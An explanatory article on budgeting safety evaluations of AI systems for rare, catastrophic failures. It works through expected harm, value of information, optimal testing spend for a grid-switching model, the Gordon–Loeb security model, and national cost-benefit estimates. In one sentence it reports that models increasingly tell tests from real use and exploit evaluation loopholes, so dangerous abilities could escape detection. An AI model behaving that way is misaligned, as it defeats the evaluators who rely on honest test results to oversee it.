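# How much to spend on evaluating AI systems for rare, severe failures

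## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system for rare, severe failures?

A safety evaluation of an AI system is any test, audit or analysis meant to find out whether the system could cause harm, and how likely that is. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, companies evaluate them before using them, and governments and outside specialists also run evaluations. Much of this work looks for fairly common failures, such as wrong answers or harmful advice. In a rare, severe failure, a system that has worked properly thousands or millions of times does something that kills people or cuts off a region's electricity. Finding such a failure takes a great deal of testing because it hardly ever appears, and the money for that testing could be spent on other things.

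### The main kinds of evaluation and what they consume

Benchmarks are usually the cheapest kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most of the expense of running one is computing. Short questions cost very little to run. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional wording sways models' decisions, made 16,564 calls to eight models for $5.35 in about nine hours. Agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools, cost more to test because every step calls the model again. A single pass through one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and teams repeat the pass after each change to the agent. On the long research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the most expensive model cost $89.90 per task on average and the cheapest about $4. A failure that occurs once in ten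 thousand runs would take ten thousand runs, on average, to appear once, and at the higher price those runs would cost roughly $900,000.

A good benchmark score is also weak evidence about the risk of disasters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones.

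In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, experts try to make the system fail in any way they can think of. This can reveal problems that are not on any fixed list, but it takes experts' time, and the results depend heavily on who they are.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure whether a system could do serious harm if someone directed it to, such as by breaking into computer networks or guiding a biological attack. Some resemble benchmarks, while others are uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without the model's help and so need volunteers and specialist supervisors. Several developers now report that their evaluations cannot rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants.

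Simulation tests the system in a software copy of its surroundings. The main cost is the engineering needed to build the copy and keep it accurate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies for operators of industrial equipment, recommends testing in stages, first on a simple rig, then in a realistic set-up that includes physical hardware, and only then in the live plant.

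In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine its methods and may run any of the tests above. Besides fees, an audit requires access to the model, internal records and staff who will answer questions, but developers have secrets to protect. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the auditing field as "developing but still immature".

Every kind of evaluation takes time, and people lose the benefits of a finished system while it sits unused. Extra spending also does not automatically make evaluations catch dangerous abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

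### Probability, severity and expected harm

Severity is the size of the loss if a failure happens, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Probability is the chance that it happens, over a stated period or number of uses. Expected harm combines the two: it is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its loss. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and losses L₁, L₂ and so on, then

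expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

A frequent, mild failure and a rare, severe one can come out exactly equal, as these invented figures show.

| Failure | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing assistant sends out wrong invoices | 1 in 2 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A plant-control assistant causes a toxic release | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100,000 |

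Older industries use the same arithmetic. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes multiplying the cost of an event by its probability to get an expected loss, normally for one year. Firms tend to treat injuries and deaths less precisely, sorting them into classes of seriousness, and may cap what they will spend on each class.

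Two failures with the same expected harm can differ in how hard they are to evaluate. Over ten years, the company in the table should see about five bad years for invoices, and it will learn from each of them. Its chance of seeing even one toxic release is about 0.1%, so it will learn almost nothing from ordinary experience about the failure that could ruin it. The MIRI essay makes a related distinction between evident failures, which operators notice in the normal course of work, and hidden ones, which they do not. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare is hidden until the driver needs it. A fault in an AI system that appears only under unusual conditions is similarly hidden.

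### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Here, a fault is a defect that makes a system produce a dangerous output under particular conditions. People may use "the probability of failure" to mean any of three things.

- **The fault probability** is the chance that the system contains the defect at all. The defect is either there or not, so this number expresses how much the evaluators do not know.
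- **The per-use probability** is the chance that the fault, if it is there, produces a dangerous output on a single use. It depends on how often the triggering conditions arise, and can differ greatly between a test and real work.
- **The yearly disaster probability** is the chance that the system causes a disaster within a year. It depends on the fault probability and the per-use probability, but also on how many times people use the system and how often a dangerous output gets past the safeguards.

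Write f for the fault probability, p for the per-use probability, n for the number of uses in a year, and d for the chance that a dangerous output gets through and does its damage. If each use is independent of the others,

yearly disaster probability = f × [1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ]

If an AI system has a fault probability of 10%, a per-use probability of one in a million, 100,000 uses a year, and safeguards that miss one dangerous output in a hundred, its yearly disaster probability is about 1 in 10,000, the same as for the toxic release in the table. Anyone who mistakes the per-use probability for the fault probability is off by a factor of 100,000.

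In this formula, an evaluation changes f. If testers establish that the fault is present, f rises from 10% to 100%, and the estimated yearly probability of disaster rises to about 1 in 1,000 until somebody repairs or withdraws the system. If they could establish that the fault is absent, the estimated probability of a disaster from it would fall to zero. Testing doesn't make the system safer by itself, so its benefit depends on what people do with the result.

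A benchmark score is closest to a per-use probability, and only for the kinds of use the benchmark contains. Converting it to a yearly figure requires several more numbers. Yu and colleagues did this for copyright infringement, starting from a 0.6% failure rate for an older OpenAI model under adversarial prompts. They multiplied this by the share of real queries that resemble such prompts (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of queries a medium-sized platform receives in a year (about 3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result was an expected liability of roughly $10,000 a year. They present it as an order-of-magnitude illustration, which is fair because only the 0.6% came from a safety test.

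### An AI model in the control room

All of these difficulties arise together when an electricity operator decides whether to let an AI model propose switching instructions for its grid. Switching means opening or closing the breakers that connect a line to the rest of the network, which control-room staff do to isolate a line for repair or to relieve an overloaded one. Power flows along every connected path, so opening one line changes the load on others, and an instruction that fixes one problem can create another.

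Grid staff work within narrow limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) counts it as a failure when a line carries more than its rated load or when voltage deviates more than 5% from its normal value. According to PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory, American operators must also run a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, using software that simulates what would happen if part of the grid failed.

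Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained a language model to propose switching plans for days when a utility shuts off lines to avoid starting wildfires. Given a summary of the situation, the model names up to three further lines to open so that fewer customers lose power. On a standard test grid with 186 lines, half of the model's plans failed a detailed power-flow calculation, which checks whether the grid could physically run that way, before the extra training. Afterwards, the failure rate fell to single digits, though some scenarios still produced bad voltages whichever method chose the plan. The experiment used 200 scenarios, some of them for training. That is enough to measure an error rate of several per cent, but not to detect a fault that appears once in a million uses.

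Chehade and Zhu want the model to be a "candidate generator", with other software checking each plan before anyone uses it. An earlier system at NREL, another US national laboratory, also suggested actions and simulated them, but left the decision to the operator. Utilities and grid operators are more cautious than researchers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that wider use is held back because outputs are uneven and some can't be audited. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes a major role for AI in tools for planners and operators at PJM, a large American grid operator, but rules out "autonomous operation of the grid". The US Energy Department is paying for AI tools that support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is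 Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). CISA is the firmest, saying that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

In the example, a person decides whether to accept the model's proposals, but this safeguard can also fail. Somebody who has approved 500 sound proposals in a row may look less closely at the next one, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew on more than 200 recorded incidents and concluded that prevention centred on the model alone can neglect failures of human oversight and harm from the setting in which people use a system. An evaluation of the switching model should therefore include the control room where it is used.

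### Why infrastructure makes severity high

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure endangers a society. Two features make a failure there unusually costly.

Power grids can suffer cascading failures. When a power line drops out, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines. If the extra load is too much for one of them, protective equipment disconnects it, and its load shifts in turn. A mistake at one point can black out places far away and stop the water pumps, trains and telephone masts that need electricity. CISA warns that using AI in industrial control can increase the risk of cascading failure, because automation ties actions more tightly together. It adds that problems can escalate before operators know about them.

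The other is that many sites may run the same model. CISA notes that vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, so operators who never consulted each other can end up with the same software. Suppose 50 operators each run a model with a 10% chance of containing a certain fault. If their models are independent, about five operators will have the fault, and the chance that all 50 do is negligible. If they share one model, there is a 90% chance that nobody has the fault and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average is five in both cases, but the shared model brings far more tail risk, the part of a risk that comes from rare, extreme outcomes, because the same heatwave could trigger the fault across the whole country. Neighbouring grids normally help each other in an emergency, but they can't if they are all in trouble. Sharing does make evaluation easier, because a single thorough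 test can serve all 50 operators.

### What else the money could do

High severity is a reason to test carefully, but no operator has an unlimited budget. Another round of benchmark runs uses money that could pay experts to attack the system or engineers to improve the simulator. The money could also fund safer design. An interlock that blocks any instruction that would overload a line, whether a person or a model wrote it, lowers the yearly probability of disaster even if no test ever finds the fault. Replacing old transformers and clearing trees from power lines also prevent blackouts and need funding. And if the model's plans would spare some customers a power cut in wildfire season, each extra month of testing delays that benefit.

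Reliability engineers handle such choices by estimating the risk if nobody does anything, then the residual risk that remains after a proposed measure. The difference, according to MIRI's engineer, is the value the measure provides. The operator has to compare options by their marginal value, which for evaluation is the harm avoided by the next unit of money, time or computing spent on it. That value can fall quickly. The first hundred simulated storms may expose a serious fault, and a second hundred of the same kind may expose nothing, at which point the money is better spent on the interlock.

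## How does expected harm justify spending on evaluation?

An evaluation of an AI model prevents harm only if its result can change a decision, for instance by leading the operator to repair the model, restrict it or leave it switched off. This benefit is called the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, because of what the operator learns from the evaluation. Calculating expected harm in dollars lets the operator compare this value with the price of the tests.

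### When a result can change a decision

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, gave the classic example in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A construction company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and it doesn't know its rivals' bids. To work out how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid, the company calculates its expected profit from the best bid it could make without that information. It then calculates its expected profit if it could learn the lowest rival bid before choosing its own. The difference is the most it should pay. If the company would make the same bid whatever it learned, the difference is zero.

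Information about a severe harm has little value if nobody can use it. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, imagines a system that accurately predicts whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The prediction could be enormously valuable if people can deflect the asteroid, but it brings little benefit otherwise.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a similar result for AI systems already in use. If a company has no capacity for repairs, or has set its repair schedule in advance, evaluation is worth nothing however many tests it runs. Evaluation is also worth nothing when repairs are free and the company makes all of them regardless of the results. For example, a grid operator that will install an interlock whatever the tests show gains nothing from testing whether it needs one.

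A company can easily pay for more evaluation findings than it can use. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored a new batch of interviews about every two weeks, but the company changed the live system only three times, and no entry in its change log cites an evaluation finding. Zhang and Esposito think this suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, though they note that a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the bottleneck, hiring another engineer would have helped more than hiring another reviewer.

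### The most that any test could be worth

A perfect test would find every fault and never raise a false alarm. Its value is an upper limit on what any real test can be worth, and it is easy to calculate because it doesn't depend on how the real test works. Suppose the AI model that proposes switching instructions for a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that will cause a $2 billion blackout unless somebody finds it. The expected harm is $2 million. If finding the fault lets the operator prevent 90% of the harm, a perfect test is worth $1.8 million, so the operator can turn down a $2 million test without knowing how accurate it is.

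A test can cost less than the value of perfect information and still not be worth buying. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) uses that value only as a ceiling, then considers what the particular experiment could teach. In one hypothetical example, a company could test an agent that issues customer refunds by running it in shadow mode, where the agent makes decisions but nobody carries them out. The trial would reveal the agent's errors but not how much money it saves, so it has no value as information about savings but may still be worth paying for as information about risk.

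The $1.8 million figure is also based on the assumption that the operator would use the model without testing it. If the model would save only $1.5 million over its life, less than the $2 million of expected harm, the sensible default is to leave it off. A perfect test would then be worth almost $1.5 million, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 it would let the operator switch the model on. A test with a 25% or lower chance of finding the fault would be worth nothing, because even after a clean result the expected harm would be too high to justify using the model.

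### From a probability to a budget

For an operator that would otherwise use the model, the value of a real test is

value = p × d × r × L

Here p is the chance that the system contains a serious fault, meaning one that will cause the disaster unless somebody removes it. It combines the chance that a fault exists with the chance that the fault causes the disaster, and it is not a per-use probability. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year therefore has a p of about 1 in 1,000 over ten years of service. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the evaluation finds a fault that is present. The share of the harm that a fix removes is r, and L is the loss.

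Spending more raises d, but each extra dollar raises it by less. A simple curve with this shape is

d(x) = 1 − exp(−x/k)

where x is the amount spent and k measures how hard the fault is to find, which depends on how many tests it takes for the fault to show itself. Spending k gives a 63% chance of detection. Spending k again gives a 63% chance of catching the fault if the first round missed it, which brings the total to 86%. The curve is a standard one in search theory, a field that *On the true detection probability* (2023) traces to a US Navy group looking for efficient ways to find hostile submarines in the Second World War.

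If k is $0.5 million for the grid model, with p, r and L as before, the operator faces these choices.

| Spent on testing | Chance of finding the fault | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented by the next dollar | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $0 | $3.60 | $0 |
| $0.25 million | 39% | $0.71 million | $2.18 | $0.46 million |
| $0.50 million | 63% | $1.14 million | $1.32 | $0.64 million |
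| $0.64 million | 72% | $1.30 million | $1.00 | $0.66 million |
| $1.00 million | 86% | $1.56 million | $0.49 | $0.56 million |
| $1.50 million | 95% | $1.71 million | $0.18 | $0.21 million |

Testing pays for as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. On this curve the next dollar prevents (prL/k) × exp(−x/k). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best amount to spend:

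x* = k ln(prL/k)

For the grid model, x* is $0.5 million × ln 3.6, or about $0.64 million. That much testing has a 72% chance of finding the fault and prevents about $1.3 million of expected harm. Spending $1.5 million would raise the chance to 95%, but the extra $0.86 million would prevent only about $0.41 million more in expected harm.

If the first dollar of testing prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, the best amount to spend is zero. With these figures, that happens when p is below about 1 in 3,600. The operator stops testing at the same probability. If $0.64 million of testing finds nothing, the chance that the fault is present falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,600, and further tests would cost more than the harm they prevent.

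Because of the logarithm, the best budget grows much more slowly than the stakes. A tenfold increase in p or L adds about $1.15 million to it. If p is 1 in 100, the operator should spend about $1.8 million, not $6.4 million.

### What false alarms cost

Tests can also raise false alarms. Engineers then spend weeks looking for a defect that doesn't exist, while customers go without the benefits of the model. If the evaluation has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and each one costs $2 million, the net gain from testing falls by about $0.1 million, from $0.66 million to $0.56 million.

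If the 5% chance applies to any evaluation, large or small, the $0.1 million is a fixed cost. It doesn't change the best amount of testing, but it raises the lowest p that justifies testing from 1 in 3,600 to about 1 in 2,000.

For rare faults, nearly all alarms are false. The grid evaluation has a 5% chance of a false alarm and only a 0.07% chance of a true one, so the chance that an alarm is real is only 1.4%. The operator should still act on it, because a 1.4% chance of preventing $1.8 billion of harm is worth about $26 million, far more than the $2 million that the response costs. People may find that hard to accept after several false alarms, and if they stop responding, the tests can no longer prevent any harm.

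### Dividing money among several risks

Most systems could contain more than one serious fault. The operator gets the most from its money when the last dollar spent on each risk prevents the same amount of harm. If another dollar spent on overload faults would prevent $3 of harm, and the last dollar spent on voltage faults prevented $1, the operator can prevent $2 more harm by moving a dollar from voltage to overload. An operator that can afford every worthwhile test should keep spending until the last dollar on each risk prevents one dollar of harm. With a smaller budget, it has to stop sooner, and some risks may get nothing.

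MIRI's reliability engineer describes a similar habit in industry, where firms facing financial risks look for measures with a high ratio of benefit to cost. If a firm can increase its budget a little at a time, it has to calculate this ratio for the next dollar, because the average over all the money spent so far can stay high long after further spending has stopped being useful.

Spending in proportion to expected harm would also be a mistake. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a hypothetical appliance manufacturer that protects its databases in steps of $1 million. One database has an 80% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, and another has a 20% chance of the same loss. The expected losses are $80 million and $20 million, yet the manufacturer does best to spend $4 million on the safer database and only $3 million on the more vulnerable one. This is because the example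 assumes that spending reduces risk fastest where the vulnerability is greatest. After the first $3 million, another million would save only about $0.6 million on the more vulnerable database, but just enough to cover its cost on the safer one.

### When tests can hardly find the fault

Suppose the grid model might also contain a fault that appears only in a rare combination of weather, demand and failed equipment. p, r and L are the same, so a perfect test would again be worth $1.8 million, but k is $1.5 million instead of $0.5 million. The best spend drops to about $0.27 million, which gives a 17% chance of finding the fault and a net gain of about $27,000. A 5% chance of a $2 million false alarm would cost more than that on average, so the operator should not test for this fault. Once k exceeds $1.8 million, testing isn't worthwhile even without false alarms.

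The expected harm from the fault is still about $2 million even though the testing budget is small, so the operator should look for another way to reduce it. An interlock that cost $0.5 million and prevented half of the harm would bring a net gain of $0.5 million, and nobody would have to find the fault first. The operator could also restrict the model to routine conditions or use it on fewer lines.

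Srivastava gives an example in which human review is an adequate safeguard only if the company limits use of its AI agent or pays for much more review. The agent handles payments, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The company will accept expected losses of $300,000 a year. Its reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a trial with 300 cases a day, the company would stay within its limit even without reviewers, so a successful trial would be almost no evidence that they could cope at full scale. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, the company would have to stop about 75% of the unsafe actions, but the reviewers would stop only about 31%. They can keep losses within the limit up to about 920 cases a day. To run all 1,644, the company would need enough reviewers to check 1,451 cases a day, more than twice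 their current capacity.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The $0.64 million figure depends on its inputs, and a small change in r has a large effect. If the operator acts on only half of what its testers find, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the best spend falls to about $0.29 million, and the net gain falls from $0.66 million to about $0.11 million. The cost of false alarms would offset nearly all of that gain. An operator with a slow repair team may do better to improve that team before buying more tests.

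The exponential curve assumes that testing starts to work with the first dollar, but a simulator may cost a lot before it runs a single useful test. If that setup cost exceeds the $0.56 million net gain, the operator shouldn't build the simulator for this fault alone, although it might pay for itself by finding several. An operator can also misjudge k. If it spends $0.64 million believing that k is $0.5 million, and k is really $1.5 million, its chance of finding the fault is about 35% and the expected harm it prevents roughly equals what it spent, not counting the cost of any false alarms.

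The calculation treats p as known, but p is an estimate and may be a poor one. Search theorists face the same difficulty, because the plan a searcher believes is best can have a true chance of success quite different from the searcher's estimate. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) analyses this gap mathematically. The operator can sometimes manage without an exact figure by working out how large p must be for the evaluation to be worth its cost. With false alarms included, the $0.64 million programme breaks even at a p of about 1 in 1,800, so two experts who put p at 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,500 can agree to go ahead.

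Zhang and Esposito use this kind of break-even question because they could not measure how much good their company's evaluations did. Every part of the service was evaluated, so they had nothing to compare it with. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month, and by September the company was receiving 428 fewer complaints a month about interviews than the earlier pattern implied. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself as long as evaluation caused at least 18% of the fall. At $25 per complaint, it would have to have caused 73%. The calculation leaves out the engineers' time and uses the September figure, which was much better than the summer average. Managers can still sensibly discuss whether the evaluations caused about a fifth of the improvement.

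Setting a single budget for ten years of service also means assuming that the system stays the same. The interviewing agent's reliability shifted even between recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation (plausible range 1 to 21 weeks), the company could no longer tell whether reliability had changed by as much as it did with the biggest release. For repeated evaluations, they derive an approximate best interval of √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a round of evaluation, q is how fast reliability drifts and κ is the cost of uncertainty about reliability. The company should therefore wait twice as long between rounds if a round becomes four times as expensive, and half as long if reliability drifts four times as fast.

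The $2 billion includes everybody's losses, but the operator may have to pay only some of them. If it bears a quarter, the value of a perfect test to the operator falls to $0.45 million. That is less than k, so the operator does best to spend nothing, even though society would gain from $0.64 million of testing. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, finds the same problem among computer users on a shared network. Each user who invests in security also protects the others, but users count only their own benefit, so they spend too little.

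### The Gordon–Loeb model

Companies face much the same question when they decide what to spend on computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the best-known model of it. A company starts with a probability v that an attack on its data will succeed and a potential loss L. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z, v), so the net benefit is

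[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should spend until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar, and spend nothing if even the first dollar saves less than that. The same equation applies to testing an AI model, with p replacing v and p × [1 − r × d(x)] replacing S.

Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of curves, the best spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. The grid example has a similar limit. If u is prL/k, the best spend as a share of the harm that a perfect test would prevent is (ln u)/u, which peaks at 1/e when u equals e. The operator should therefore never spend more than about $0.66 million looking for the fault, however hard it is to find. If k were only $0.05 million, spending $0.18 million would give a 97% chance of finding the fault, and there would be little reason to spend more. If k were very large, the chance of finding the fault would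 be too low to justify the search. The best budget is highest for faults that are moderately hard to find, and the grid example is close to that peak.

The 37% is a maximum, not a recommended amount. For one simple curve in Gordon and Loeb's article, the best amount to spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. For another, the company should spend nothing on data that are already safe or on data so exposed that protection would cost too much. With one setting of that curve and a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%.

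Lelarge later proved the limit for every curve on which each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This condition is natural when a company has many independent protections available and buys the most effective ones first. It fails when a finite sum can remove a risk completely, because the last few dollars then remove all the remaining risk. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used curves that reach zero risk at a finite sum to show that the best spend can approach 50% of the expected loss within Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions. When Willemson dropped one technical requirement about how smooth the curve must be, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%.

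An exhaustive check of an AI system could behave this way. The grid model that Chehade and Zhu trained can name up to three of 186 lines, which allows about 1.07 million possible plans for any one state of the grid, and a computer might be able to check them all. If a complete check cost $1.7 million and the chance of finding the fault rose in a straight line with spending, each dollar would prevent about $1.06 of harm. The operator should then pay for the whole check, which would cost 94% of what a perfect test is worth. But demand and weather vary continuously, so no finite list of checks would cover every state of a real grid.

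Spending above the limit can also be worthwhile when there are fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security in place and is deciding how much to add. An operator that first had to build a $0.3 million simulator would spend $0.94 million in total, or 47% of the expected harm, and would still come out about $0.26 million ahead after subtracting the cost of false alarms.

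For severe AI failures, the most important restriction in Gordon and Loeb's model is on the size of the loss. They assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it is indifferent between losing $2 million for certain and running a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $2 billion. They consider this reasonable for ordinary security losses but unrealistic for catastrophic ones, and they exclude the "protection of national/public assets" from their model. If a $2 billion loss would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to pay more than $2 million to avoid the risk, and Gordon and Loeb expect optimal spending to be higher for more risk-averse companies. The 37% limit is therefore not a reason to cap spending on evaluations for failures that could black out a region.

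## How much would cost-benefit analysis spend on AI catastrophes?

A government deciding how much its country should spend on AI risk has to count everybody's losses, including those that no operator would pay for. In a catastrophe, most of the loss would be deaths. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, therefore needs a price for a small reduction in the risk of dying.

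### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the money would save one of them. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures how much money people would trade for small reductions in risk, and doesn't put a price on any particular person's life.

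Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can infer it from behavior, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

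These studies usually deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000. Estimates of the risk from AI are often 1% or more, at least a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts with the Covid pandemic. He notes that the United States, faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that high. In one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

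If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This is a ceiling, because it is the value of removing the whole risk, and the spending might remove only part of it.

To allow for that, Jones models the risk of extinction as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × exp(−αx)]

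Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, and α measures how well spending works. This is the exponential curve from the grid example, with a floor added for the risk that money can't remove. Jones sets α based on how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of that is removable, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The country spends for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

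Jones reports these results, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
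| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying most of the other inputs. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. The best amount was zero in 33%, mostly cases in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Assuming a baseline risk of 0.1%, or spending that is a fifth as effective, is enough on its own to lower the best amount to zero.

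The results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 ceiling. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In the model, this reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1 but values a life at 180, its worth in single years of consumption. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount would also drop to zero in most of the simulated cases.

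Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit supports the same conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a ceiling on what organisations spend to control their AI agents, and it should also apply to Jones's curve. The removable harm in the baseline is $50,000 per person, so the best budget could not exceed 37% of that, about $18,000 per person, however well the spending worked.

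Spending can still be justified after the units are corrected, but the answer depends much more on the inputs. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the first dollar buys about $2 of safety even under the baseline's pessimistic assumption about how much spending reduces risk. The answer depends just as much on how effective the spending is. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person, and in the baseline it would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is worth $3,300 per person. If a year's GDP could remove 99% of the removable risk, the most favourable value that Jones considers, the same budget would lower the risk by about 0.18 points, which is worth $18,000 per person.

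Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether society should develop transformative AI at all. In their baseline, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, but development is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. On that view, a country facing a 1% risk should hold off until someone finds a way to reduce it. They put current safety spending at close to 0% of GDP and conclude that this is far too little if development can't be halted.

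### A case that leaves out future generations

Some arguments for preventing catastrophes rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

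In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

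Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme covers all three dangers and would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole cost came at the start and the whole benefit ten years later, and still get $646 billion. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

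The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that are all consistent with what we know, and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and they may be right, but nobody has measured the reduction. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would reduce an American's risk of death by only about 0.005 points, a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley's programme also tackles pandemics and nuclear war, but a tenfold gap is enough to turn a good investment into a bad one.

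AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme. On the cautious $646 billion valuation, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The AI measures could still fail this test while the programme as a whole passed. The historical record separately supports the pandemic measures, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Pandemics as bad as Covid seem to come about once a century, and Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

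### When expected harm has no finite value

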